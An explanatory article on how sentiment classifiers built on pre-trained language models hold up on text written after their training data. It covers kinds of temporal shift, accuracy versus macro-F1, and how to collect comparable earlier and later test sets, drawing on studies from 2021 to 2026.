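# Do sentiment classifiers built on pre-trained language models hold up on later text?

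## Background: sentiment classifiers and the dates that matter

A sentiment classifier labels the opinion in a piece of text as positive, negative or neutral, or with a number of stars. Companies use these classifiers on reviews, posts and customer messages that nobody has time to read. Most are trained on a collection of labeled texts from one period, then used on text written later, sometimes years later, when products, slang and the way people use a platform may have changed. An ordinary test, on examples from the original collection, doesn't show whether the classifier still works on the later text.

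*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) includes a restaurant review that begins "What a beautiful store and amazing experience!" The correct output is 4 out of 5, because the reviewer gave four stars. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) uses two labels for tweets, positive and negative. "I think I'm in love" is labeled positive, and a complaint that another user "is making me very upset" is labeled negative.

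Sentiment labels are somewhat arbitrary. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) labelled Amazon reviews with more than three stars "positive" and all others "negative", so even a lukewarm three-star review counts as negative. *Drift Happens* (2026), which also uses Amazon reviews, predicts the number of stars instead. *GermEval 2017* (Wojatzki, Ruppert and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest in which teams classified messages about the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. There, "neutral" covers a question about booking child tickets in the app, as one would expect, but also messages that mix praise with criticism and messages that have nothing to do with the railway.

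### Three ways to build one

A model trained from scratch has had no earlier training on text, so it learns nearly everything from the labelled examples. The GermEval organisers supplied a simple system of this kind for comparison. It counts the words in a message, looks some of them up in a ready-made list of positive and negative words, and combines the results with a support vector machine, which finds the weights that best separate the classes. A word that appears in neither the labelled examples nor the list has no useful weight, which is a weakness once people start using new words. Neural networks can also be trained from scratch, starting with random numbers to represent each word.

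Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned something of the language through pre-training on a very large body of unlabelled text. To pre-train BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, developers hide some of the words and train the network to fill them in. The developer of a classifier then trains the same network a little further on labelled examples of one task. Pre-training uses far more text than fine-tuning. In *Re-Evaluating GermEval17 Using German Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aßenmacher, Corvonato and Heumann (2021) took German versions of BERT, each with 110 million adjustable numbers and some pre-trained on 16 gigabytes of text, and fine-tuned them with four passes over about 19,000 labelled railway messages. Luu and colleagues describe an optional stage in between, continued pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on more unlabelled text, closer to the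 kind it will eventually be used on.

In prompting, the user asks a large language model for the sentiment of a text and takes the reply as the label, without training the model further. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the instruction comes without labelled examples, and few-shot prompting if it comes with a handful. Researchers still use fine-tuning too. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, tested both methods on 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Fine-tuning raised the macro-F1 scores (explained below) of three open multilingual models by 29 to 43 points, but the best score, 62.2, came from OpenAI's GPT-5 with a few examples in the prompt.

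### Three dates

Any test of a fine-tuned classifier over time involves three dates:

- the pre-training cut-off, which is the date of the latest text used in pre-training;
- the date of the labelled training data;
- the date of the test text.

The relevant date for labelled data is when people wrote the texts, which may be well before anyone labelled them. The main GermEval messages, for example, date from May 2015 to June 2016, while the organisers' records of annotator agreement run from July 2016 to January 2017.

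It is tempting to picture the three dates in that order, with pre-training first and the test last. In published experiments the order is often different. Here is the timeline for one of the classifiers that Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested, built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT:

| Period | What dates from it |
|---|---|
| February 2014 to December 2016 | The 5,000 labelled tweets for fine-tuning |
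| January 2018 to 1 January 2019 | The 1,344 labelled tweets for testing |
| February 2019 | The latest text in RoBERTa's pre-training |

The labels are between one and nearly five years older than the 2018 test tweets, but the pre-training text runs past the end of the test period. The classifier therefore learned general language patterns from fairly recent text, even though its labels were old. The same is true of all ten models in that study, whose pre-training cut-offs range from February 2019 to December 2022. A classifier in daily use lacks this advantage because the text it must label is newer than all its training data.

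Continued pre-training moves the cut-off again. In *Domain Adaptation of Transformer-Based Models Using Unlabeled Data*, Idrissi-Yaghir, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) collected 1,199,280 unlabelled tweets containing the word "bahn" to further train a German model, which they then fine-tuned and tested on the GermEval messages. The tweets date from January 2017 to October 2021, while the newest GermEval message is from January 2017.

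Some classifiers have only two of the three dates. A word-count model has no pre-training cut-off. With a zero-shot prompt, the user chooses no labelled training data, so only the cut-off and the date of the test text remain. Examples in a few-shot prompt do have a date, but the user can replace them in minutes.

### Synchronic and diachronic test sets

A synchronic test set is labelled text from the same period as the classifier's labelled training data. A diachronic test set is text gathered and labelled in the same way but written in one or more later periods. If the later texts came from a different website, or were labelled under different instructions, a lower score might have nothing to do with time.

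The terms "diachronic" (across time) and "synchronic" (within one period) come from linguistics. *A Wind of Change* (2019), a study of how computers can detect changes in word meaning, uses them in this older sense. Its diachronic comparison is between documents from 1750–1799 and 1850–1899, while its synchronic comparison is between general language and the language of a specialised field.

Wojatzki and colleagues introduced the terms "synchronic" and "diachronic" to sentiment classification. They randomly split German railway messages from 2015 and 2016 into training, development and test sets, and called the test set of 2,566 messages synchronic. To check the robustness of the competing systems, they prepared and annotated another 1,842 messages from November 2016 to January 2017 in the same way, and called these diachronic. Aßenmacher and colleagues and Idrissi-Yaghir and colleagues used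 the same data and terms when they applied pre-trained models to the task. The terms do not seem to be used much outside work on this collection.

Other work uses different names for synchronic and diachronic test sets. *LongEval*, a 2023 evaluation campaign, calls its synchronic test set "within-time" and its diachronic sets "short" and "long", depending on how long after the training period their data was written. It calls the time between training and testing the "temporal gap".

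The "in-time" and "out-of-time" settings of Ushio and Camacho-Collados use the same test tweets but different training data. The out-of-time model trains only on tweets from before the test period. The in-time model trains on a sample of the same size that also includes tweets from the test period, but none of the test tweets themselves. In their work on "temporal misalignment", Luu and colleagues also keep the test set fixed and vary the age of the training data. This design measures how much newer labels would help, which Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish from how much an unchanged model declines. A train-by-test matrix, which gives results for each training period on each test period, allows both comparisons.

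"Diachronic" is also used more loosely. Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, use it for the accuracy of models over several years of social media. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, use it for the dated Twitter text on which they trained a series of language models, rather than for a test set.

### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. It is easy to understand but can be misleading when one class is much larger than the others. The table below uses invented numbers to show how a classifier might label 100 messages, with the classes in roughly the same proportions as in GermEval's diachronic test set. Each row holds the messages of one true class, and the columns show the labels the classifier gave them.

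| True class | Labelled negative | Labelled neutral | Labelled positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Neutral | 6 | 60 | 1 | 67 |
| Positive | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 73 | 3 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 18 + 60 + 2 = 80, so accuracy is 0.80, even though the classifier found only two of the six positive messages.

F1 looks at one class at a time. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are right, with recall, the share of the class that the classifier found:

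F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the negative class, precision is 18/24 = 0.75 and recall is 18/27 = 0.67, which gives an F1 of 0.71. The neutral class has an F1 of 0.86. For the positive class, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/6, which gives an F1 of 0.44. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, (0.71 + 0.86 + 0.44) / 3 = 0.67. Many papers multiply this by 100 and report 67.

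The gap between 0.80 and 0.67 comes mostly from the six positive messages, which carry a third of the weight in macro-F1 but 6% in accuracy. The two measures differ more for a program that labels every message neutral. In the real diachronic set, where 1,237 of the 1,842 messages are neutral, its accuracy is 0.67 and its macro-F1 is 0.27.

Macro-F1, however, is sensitive to single errors on rare classes. If the classifier in the table labeled one more positive message as neutral, accuracy would fall by one point, from 0.80 to 0.79, but macro-F1 would fall by nearly seven, from 0.67 to 0.60. When a class has so few examples, a drop caused by one message can be mistaken for the effect of two years.

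Studies of sentiment over time use different scores, so a two-point fall in one is not equivalent to a two-point fall in another. Luu and colleagues report macro-F1. Ushio and Camacho-Collados balanced the two classes in their training tweets and report accuracy. Agarwal and Nenkova report F1 for negative reviews alone because positive reviews make up about 80% of their data and are little affected by time. The GermEval papers use micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all classes before computing the score and equals accuracy when every text gets exactly one label.

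### How the question arose

For much of the 2010s, sentiment classifiers mostly used word counts with support vector machines and similar methods, and later used fixed lists of numbers that represented word meanings. Agarwal and Nenkova describe a test from the end of that period, in which Lukes and Søgaard (2018) trained models on product reviews from 2001–2004 and from 2008–2011 and tested them on reviews from 2012–2015. Entrants in the 2017 GermEval contest used word lists, decision trees and neural networks that predate BERT. Pre-trained models spread from 2018 and reopened the question of how classifiers perform on later text, because a classifier now also had knowledge of the language from text other than its labelled examples, and that text had its own date. Agarwal and Nenkova complained in 2021 that methods had changed too quickly for anyone to understand how this knowledge alters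 a classifier's performance over time. Prompted models have since joined the comparison, and *Exploring the Limits of LLMs for German Text Classification* (2025) covers zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and fine-tuning on five sets of German social media text. *Drift Happens* compares different kinds of neural network on 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023.

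## What changes in text over time, and which tasks it harms

A classifier can score lower on later text because people use new words, because more of them are complaining, or because a word has turned from an insult into praise. A tester can't tell from the lower score alone which change caused it, so they should work out beforehand which changes are plausible and how each would affect the score.

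### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a text and y for its label. The probability of meeting a given text with a given label splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) is the probability of a text x, and p(y | x) is the probability that this text has label y. Temporal distribution shift means that the joint probability p(x, y) differs between two periods. *Drift Happens* uses the standard names for three ways this can happen.

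In covariate shift, the texts change but the relation between text and label does not. For example, restaurant reviews might begin to mention curbside pickup. "Curbside pickup was quick and the staff were lovely" is a positive review, and a classifier that relies on "quick" and "lovely" will label it correctly even if "curbside pickup" never appeared in its training data. Covariate shift does harm mainly when the unfamiliar words express the opinion.

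Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), which means the same words should get a different label than before. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey of the field, gives "sick" and "fire" as words that may move from negative to positive. A classifier trained before the change could label "the soundtrack is sick" as negative. Concept drift can also happen without a change in language. If customers become more generous with their ratings, a review that used to come with four stars will come with five.

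Label shift is a change in p(y), the mix of labels. The formula above doesn't include p(y), which appears when the same probability is split the other way, as p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y). In a pure case, happy and unhappy customers write exactly as they did before, but a smaller share are unhappy.

This is enough to move a score. Take an invented classifier that catches 80% of negative reviews and wrongly marks 10% of positive reviews as negative. Give it 1,000 reviews from each of two years and keep both of those rates fixed:

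| | Earlier year: 200 negative, 800 positive | Later year: 100 negative, 900 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews labelled negative | 160 | 80 |
| Positive reviews labelled negative | 80 | 90 |
| Precision, negative class | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Recall, negative class | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, negative class | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| F1, positive class | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |

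The F1 of the negative class falls by 13 points, although the classifier labels positive and negative reviews correctly at the same rates as before. Precision falls because there are now more positive reviews to mislabel as negative and fewer negative ones to find. Accuracy rises slightly. If F1 drops for a shrinking class and rises for a growing one while accuracy hardly changes, the label mix is the first thing to check.

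Label shift also changes the best answer for ambiguous texts. Suppose "it does the job, I suppose" appears in 6% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones. If 20% of all reviews are negative, 60% of the reviews with this phrase are negative, and "negative" is the better guess. If only 10% of all reviews are negative, 40% of the reviews with this phrase are negative, and "positive" is the better guess. So p(y | x) has changed too, even though people use the words in the same way. Although the three kinds of shift are distinct in theory, they are hard to separate in real data, and Luu and colleagues did not try to.

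### Words that change meaning within a year

On social media, words can change meaning within months. *TempoWiC* (Loureiro, 2022) presents a test of such changes, made up of 3,297 pairs of English tweets. Both tweets in a pair contain the same word, but one is from a day when the word was trending and the other is from exactly a year earlier. The task is to decide whether the word means the same thing in both.

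In August 2019, someone wrote about wearing a "face mask" as a beauty treatment. A year later, someone wrote that customers kept confusing two colleagues who wore masks at work. "Folklore" meant traditional tales in a 2019 tweet, but in 2020 it referred to an album that a shop had in stock. "Frisk" meant a body search in both February 2019 and February 2020.

The annotators judged the meaning different in all 100 pairs for "delta", which by August 2021 was the name of a coronavirus variant. The share was 76% for "mask", 54% for "frisk", 9% for "bullpen" and 3% for "teargas". These shares don't represent ordinary vocabulary, because Loureiro started with 210 trending words, had annotators look at ten pairs for each, and kept only the words for which more than three pairs showed a change. The judgements are also hard to make, and the three people who labelled each pair reached only moderate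 agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

The task was also difficult for language models of the time. The best system reached a macro-F1 of 70, against 50 for random guessing. It compared a language model's internal representations of the word in the two tweets. That model's training data included no tweets from after 2019, before any of the words trended. A model of the same design trained on tweets up to 2021 scored 64. Prior exposure to the new meaning was evidently not essential, since the rest of the tweet often makes it clear.

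Most of the words on the list are nouns and names, such as "turnip", "ventilator", "recount" and "vanguard", which express no opinion by themselves. A sentiment classifier can misunderstand the word "mask" and still recognize that a customer is annoyed. Errors are more likely when a changed word does express an opinion. "Positive" is an obvious candidate, because in 2020 "I tested positive" became a common way to report bad news.

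### Why a more surprised model can still do its task

The usual measure of how well a language model fits a text is perplexity, which is calculated from the probability the model gave to each word before seeing it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | the words before it) )

N is the number of words. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

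*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how perplexity rises on later text. It compared a model trained on documents up to September 2017 with a control trained on the same amount of text, including documents from 2018 and 2019. It tested both models on the same 24,000 documents from those two years. On a large news collection, the older model's perplexity was 21.3, 16% worse than the control's 18.4. The difference was 6% on a second news collection and 8% on scientific abstracts, and it grew with each month between the training period and the test documents. A model 60% larger became outdated just as fast.

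The extra perplexity grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster in politics and sport than in writing about lifestyle. On one of the news collections, perplexity was 22 over all words but 110 over words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok". Perplexity was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document and 76 the second time, provided the first mention was still within the text available to the model, because the model could use that mention to predict the word.

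None of this necessarily hurts a classifier, which needs only the words that separate one label from another, while perplexity depends on every word. An older model would assign a very low probability to the product name in "the Zorbit 9 has a dreadful screen", but "dreadful" is enough to label the review negative. Any change in p(x) can affect perplexity, but it lowers a task score only if it changes the evidence for y.

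Lazaridou and colleagues found that older pre-training text harmed one task but not another. They asked models who held a given office in 2019, with no document to consult, and accuracy fell substantially as the pre-training text ended further before that year. They also gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both scored an F1 of 0.47. The contrast makes sense because the articles contained the answers, though one year is a short gap and an F1 of 0.47 is far from good. Sentiment classification usually resembles the second task, since the opinion is in the text.

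These models had a few hundred million parameters. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same split between fit and task score with current models. Their small language models, each trained on a single year of web text, predicted text less well as the gap between training year and test year grew. But when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated tasks, it did worse at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers and better at answering questions about more recent news. The news questions cover 2007 to 2020, well in the past for a 2026 model, so this trend can't mean that the model was out of date. Questions from some years may be easier for it than questions from others.

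### Eight tasks with the same model

Luu and colleagues compared the broadest range of tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on eight tasks with at least five years of data each. For each task, they divided the labelled data into periods, trained separately on the same amount of data from each period, tested on fixed sets, and averaged five runs with different random seeds.

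To sum up a task in one number, they took each test period t and each training period t′ and calculated how far the score fell short of the score with same-period labels:

D(t′ → t) = −(S(t′ → t) − S(t → t)) × sign(t′ − t)

S is the score. The sign term makes losses from older and newer training data fall on one straight line instead of a V. The slope of that line, averaged over the test periods, is the number of points lost per period of distance. It was 7.72 for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet, 5.46 for telling which of three publishers an article came from, and 0.26 for predicting the stars on a Yelp review. The Yelp trend was the only one not statistically significant, with a correlation of 0.30 between loss and distance. Luu and colleagues warn that how they divided the data into periods affects these slopes, so small differences between tasks mean little.

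The table compares two models on the latest test period, one trained on the oldest labels and one on labels from that period. Scores are macro-F1, except for summarisation, which is scored with Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | Latest test period | Oldest labels | Same-period labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 2015–2016 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 35.8 |
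| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 2020 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
| Type of a scientific term | 2010–2016 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 15.3 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 2018–2020 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Framing of a news article | 2015–2016 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 7.4 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 2019 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 5.7 |
| News summarisation | 2015–2016 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 2.8 |
| Stars of a Yelp review | 2019 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |

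In the party task, both the link between a tweet's content and its author's party and the mix of labels changed. In 2015 a tweet attacking the president probably came from a Republican, and in 2018 it probably came from a Democrat, which is concept drift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model trained on 2015 labels would have learned to favor the Republican label, so part of its later drop in score comes from the label mix rather than from changes in language. Label mix can't explain the drop on every task, however, because Luu and colleagues balanced the publishers' labels and the score still fell sharply.

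The Yelp result is encouraging for sentiment classification, but the vocabulary of the reviews also barely changed. When Luu and colleagues compared the 10,000 most frequent words of each period, they found considerable shifts in most of the other collections. Performance on Yelp may have been stable because sentiment classification is a stable task or because people write about restaurants in much the same way every year. One sentiment task on one kind of text is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

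### Evolving hate speech

Hate speech detection is a useful comparison because, like sentiment classification, it concerns attitude. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on this task without further training, from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In their first experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues had models classify English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not, and computed F1 separately for each year. For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on the rest. For the open model mT0-large, it fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on the others. GPT-4o had the best average F1, 0.71, but its F1 on hateful posts still fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations, and give the example of "gammon", a kind of ham that became a political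 insult in Britain.

However, a change in the label mix can also make the score for one class fall while the other rises, and the published scores allow a rough check. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of zero on hateful posts every year, which suggests that it labelled every post non-hateful. For such a model, the F1 on non-hateful posts depends only on their share of the sample, s: F1 = 2s / (1 + s). Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that this share rose from about 50% to about 71%. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates for each class, this change alone would have lowered its F1 on hateful posts from 0.76 to about 0.63, close to the actual 0.60. So most of the apparent decline probably comes from hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample. GPT-4o does seem to have become somewhat less accurate, because its F1 on non-hateful posts should have risen to about 0.78 but reached only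 0.74.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a neologism from 2020–2023 that left the meaning unchanged, then counted how often each model changed its label. Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the sentences. The rate was 16.0% for FLAN-T5-large, 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation tool that also had the best macro-F1 on these sentences. Because the meaning stayed the same, the label changes must come from the new wording, so this experiment is better evidence that vocabulary matters than the yearly scores are.

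Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four ordinary hate speech benchmarks and concluded that high scores there don't carry over to evolving language. The rank correlations between these benchmarks and the yearly test ranged from −0.15 to −0.28. But with so few models, every 90% interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no relation or even a weak positive one.

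### Results from 2026 on other tasks

More recent work has found steep declines on several tasks. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) fine-tuned four multilingual models to predict whether Ukrainian courts granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. Models trained on decisions from 2008–2013 lost 11.2 to 27.2 points of macro-F1 on decisions from 2022–2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion.

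Part of that loss comes from harder cases. One of the models, XLM-R Base, fell 20.3 points, from 67.2 to 46.9, but a copy trained on the wartime decisions reached only 60.3 on the same test set. Newer labels would have recovered 13.4 points, and the other 7 or so reflect the greater difficulty of the later cases. The wartime model scored 69.3 on the pre-war decisions, higher than the model trained on them. Ovcharov explains that new law adds to old law more than it replaces it, so a model trained on later decisions learns about both.

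*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) includes a classifier that predicts which Stack Exchange questions will attract attention. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a popular question above an unpopular one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. Guessing gives 0.5. Unfamiliar words would probably push a classifier towards guessing, so a score below 0.5 suggests that some of what used to attract readers had begun to put them off. Retraining every quarter brought the score back up.

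The benefit of new labels can also be modest. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to name the weakness behind a reported software vulnerability. For the same number of labelled examples, taking them all from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's reports by 2.6 points on average. Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of year and number of examples that they tried.

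### Do names and events explain the difference?

A common explanation for why some tasks decline and others don't fits some of the evidence, but several results contradict it. According to this explanation, performance declines on tasks that depend on names, events and the language of particular groups, while sentiment classification holds up because words like "terrible" and "delicious" keep their meaning. This fits the extremes of the table above and Ushio and Camacho-Collados's five-task comparison on Twitter, where sentiment was among the stable tasks.

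The most awkward result comes from classifying names in tweets by type, which lost only 0.96 points per period even though the task consists entirely of names. New names are harmless when the sentence explains them, as an example from Luu and colleagues shows. In a tweet that mentions "My twin sister, Finola", a model can classify Finola as a person without having seen the name before.

Performance can also decline when changes in names contribute little. Ovcharov replaced people's names in the court decisions with placeholders, and the scores still fell, although the text still contained new wartime offences and procedures. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained a detector to tell human sentences in scientific abstracts from machine-written ones. With training text from 2010, it recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from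 2020. The AI versions were rewrites of the same abstracts, so the two classes shared their subject matter and the detector had to rely largely on style, which had changed over the ten years.

Sentiment is not always stable either. *Drift Happens* reports that models predicting Amazon stars made larger errors on reviews from after their training period. For the worst of them, the squared error rose from about 0.70 to 0.82. Each star rating was weighted equally, so a surplus of five-star reviews could not explain the rise. Networks that read words in order deteriorated most. A simpler network that averages the words regardless of order deteriorated less, so a weaker version of the explanation is still possible, in which individual evaluative words may be more stable over time than the ways people combine them. In the same study, most models lost only about three points when sorting scientific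 papers by subject, though new terms appear in science all the time.

Finally, losses can differ widely even between datasets that share a task and a topic. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination* compared random splits with chronological ones on several sets of tweets about vaccines. On one English set, BERT's F1 was 15.9 points lower when it had to predict later tweets. On the two other English sets, it was 2.4 and 1.9 points lower. The set with the large loss covers only November and December 2020, which is little time for language to change. Accuracy on it fell by just 4.9 points, so a changed label mix may again be partly responsible. Random splits also put near-identical tweets in both training and test data, which inflated the score used as the baseline.

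The type of task explains the harm less well than whether the evidence for the label is in the text and still means what it used to mean. This distinction separates the sister called Finola and the questions about news articles from the office-holders and the party of an angry politician. It was drawn after the fact, and nobody has tested it by sorting examples in advance. If it is right, a sentiment collection will contain texts of both kinds. "The battery is awful" needs no outside knowledge, but "this phone is another Galaxy Note 7" is damning only to someone who knows that this Samsung phone caught fire in 2016. A model whose pre-training data and labels both end in 2015 has no information about the fires. Such remarks are probably rare in restaurant reviews and more common in posts about politics or shares.

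## Collecting and labelling the earlier and later test sets

An earlier and a later test set should differ as little as possible except in when people wrote the texts, but it is hard to match them in everything else. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using only photographs uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Image classifiers still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set than on the original. If the two sets had been tweets from 2016 and 2021, most people would have attributed the drop to changing language.

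### One recipe for both periods

The best protection is to write down one collection procedure and run it on both periods with the same code:

1. Take both sets from the same website, through the same access route.
2. Use the same search query, or none. A list of hashtags from 2016 finds fewer and less typical users by 2021, so a random sample of posts is safer.
3. Run one version of one language detector over everything.
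4. Apply the same length limits.
5. Draw equal numbers of texts from each month.
6. Limit the number of texts per user and drop accounts that look automated.
7. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, checking the training data and both test sets together.
8. Record everything that still differs.

In *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab*, Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues (2023) kept English tweets of at least five words and at most 140 characters, removed retweets, replies and tweets with links, and sampled equally from every month and from four length ranges. Agarwal and Nenkova controlled length more simply, by using only the first 50 words of each Amazon review.

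*Named Entity Recognition in Twitter* (2022) also spreads its 11,382 tweets almost evenly over the months, so that the amount of data doesn't affect the comparison. Sentiment varies by season, since many December reviews mention gifts and late parcels. The later German railway messages all come from one winter, when delays could have made them different from the earlier ones without any lasting change in how people write.

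Duplicates shared by the training data and the earlier test set, like the vaccine tweets in the previous section, raise only the earlier score, which can make the classifier appear to get worse over time. Users who post often cause a similar problem, because the classifier learns their habits.

Deleted posts are difficult to allow for because, by the time a tester collects both sets, users and moderators have had years longer to delete the older posts. Yin, Alkhalifa and Zubiaga (2021), in *The emojification of sentiment on social media*, avoided this problem by building their collection, TM-Senti, from an archive of Twitter's public 1% stream. TM-Senti contains 184 million tweets in seven languages from January 2013 to June 2020. An archive can still be uneven across years. TM-Senti has 27.9 million English tweets from 2013 but only 7.2 million from 2019, and Yin and colleagues suspect that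 Twitter changed how it drew the sample.

Some differences between the test sets will remain, and the tester should measure them. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) matched a set of 1996 news articles with articles from 2020. The average sentence was 12.7 words long in the old set and 23.6 in the new one, mainly because the old set contained many tables of sports results. They reported this and repeated the comparison without the tables. Removing the tables made no difference to the models' scores.

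### Longer tweets and the end of free data

*Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition* (Rijhwani and Preoțiuc-Pietro, 2020) presents a well-known collection of 2,000 tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019, with the names of people, places and organisations marked. In late 2017, Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that the 2018 tweets are longer and contain more names. So 2,000 tweets from 2018 contain more training material than 2,000 from 2016, and a model trained on the 2018 tweets may do better on 2019 tweets for that reason alone. Someone who compared only 2018 with the earlier years would overestimate the value of recent labels.

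Longer tweets could make sentiment easier or harder to classify, because they give the classifier more clues but also have room for both praise and complaint. Keeping only tweets of up to 140 characters, as in LongEval, makes the periods more comparable, but the later set no longer represents what people post. A tester can report results on both versions, using the one with the limit to measure the effect of time and the one without it to estimate performance in use.

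Access to the data has changed too. The LongEval tweets came through a free programme for academics that Twitter, now X, closed in 2023. X now sells access, and it lets paying subscribers write posts of thousands of characters. Anyone who continues an old Twitter collection today will probably have to change the access route, and perhaps the sample size or even the platform, just as the later period begins. The effect of these changes then cannot be separated from the effect of time. It is better to collect the earlier period again through the new route, if the old posts are still available, or to use reviews from a site with a continuous archive.

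### AI-written posts and reviews

Test sets collected since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are also likely to contain texts that a language model wrote or polished. These texts may be easier to classify if they state the opinion in standard phrases, or harder if polite wording obscures a complaint. Either way, they can distort the comparison with the earlier set. For example, a classifier's accuracy on human-written reviews might fall from 85% to 82%, while its accuracy on AI-written reviews is 95%. If a quarter of the later reviews are AI-written, its overall accuracy on the later set is 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 95% ≈ 85%, which hides the decline on human-written reviews.

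Filtering out these texts with an AI detector can add a new bias, because detectors are classifiers too and become less accurate on later text. The detector for scientific abstracts described in the previous section recognised fewer sentences from 2020 as human than from 2010, though people wrote both sets. Anyone who took its output at face value would have concluded that machine-written text nearly doubled in the decade before chatbots became common. Used as a filter, it would have removed more of the later human sentences than of the earlier ones, and probably those that differed most from older writing. Estimates of how many reviews are AI-written are suspect for the same reason if they rely on a detector that nobody has tested on human text from each period.

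Three test sets work better than two here: one from the training period, one from shortly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and one recent. Chatbot-written text can't explain a drop in performance between the first two. In the recent set, the tester should keep AI-written texts if the classifier will be used on such texts.

### Where the labels come from

Errors in the test labels also affect the score. With two classes, and labels that are wrong independently of the classifier's own mistakes,

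measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the classifier's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. Take a classifier that is right 90% of the time in both periods. If 5% of the earlier labels and 10% of the later ones are wrong, its measured accuracy falls from 86% to 82%, although nothing about the classifier or the language has changed.

Each source of labels has its own way of going wrong:

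| Source of labels | How it can create apparent drift | How it can hide real drift |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings | The site changes its rating form | The tester drops the middle ratings, which leaves only the clearest reviews |
| Emojis and emoticons | A symbol changes its meaning, but the list of symbols stays the same | The method finds only people who still use the listed symbols |
| Human annotators | A less careful team labels the later set | Annotators misread older posts in the light of later events |
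| Another model | The model's knowledge ends between the two periods | The model makes the same mistakes as the classifier |

Star ratings record the writer's own opinion at the time, and reviews that have them don't need separate labelling. The tester still has to turn the ratings into classes. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, used only book reviews with one or five stars, while Agarwal and Nenkova kept the middle ratings. Using only one-star and five-star reviews makes the task easier and leaves out the lukewarm ones, where a small change in wording or in customers' standards is most likely to affect the score. A stable score on these reviews is therefore weaker evidence that a classifier holds up on later text than a stable score across all ratings.

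TM-Senti takes its labels from a fixed list of 140 emojis and emoticons, half positive, such as ":)", and half negative, such as ":(". A tweet with positive symbols counts as positive and one with negative symbols as negative. Yin and colleagues discarded the few tweets that had both. They compared this method with human labels on 731 tweets:

| Symbols in the tweet | Humans: positive | Humans: neutral | Humans: negative |
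|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 510 | 95 | 19 |
| Negative | 9 | 27 | 71 |

Outright contradictions are rare, but human readers judged only two thirds of the tweets with negative symbols to be negative. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because Yin and colleagues had used the same human-labelled data to remove ambiguous emoticons.

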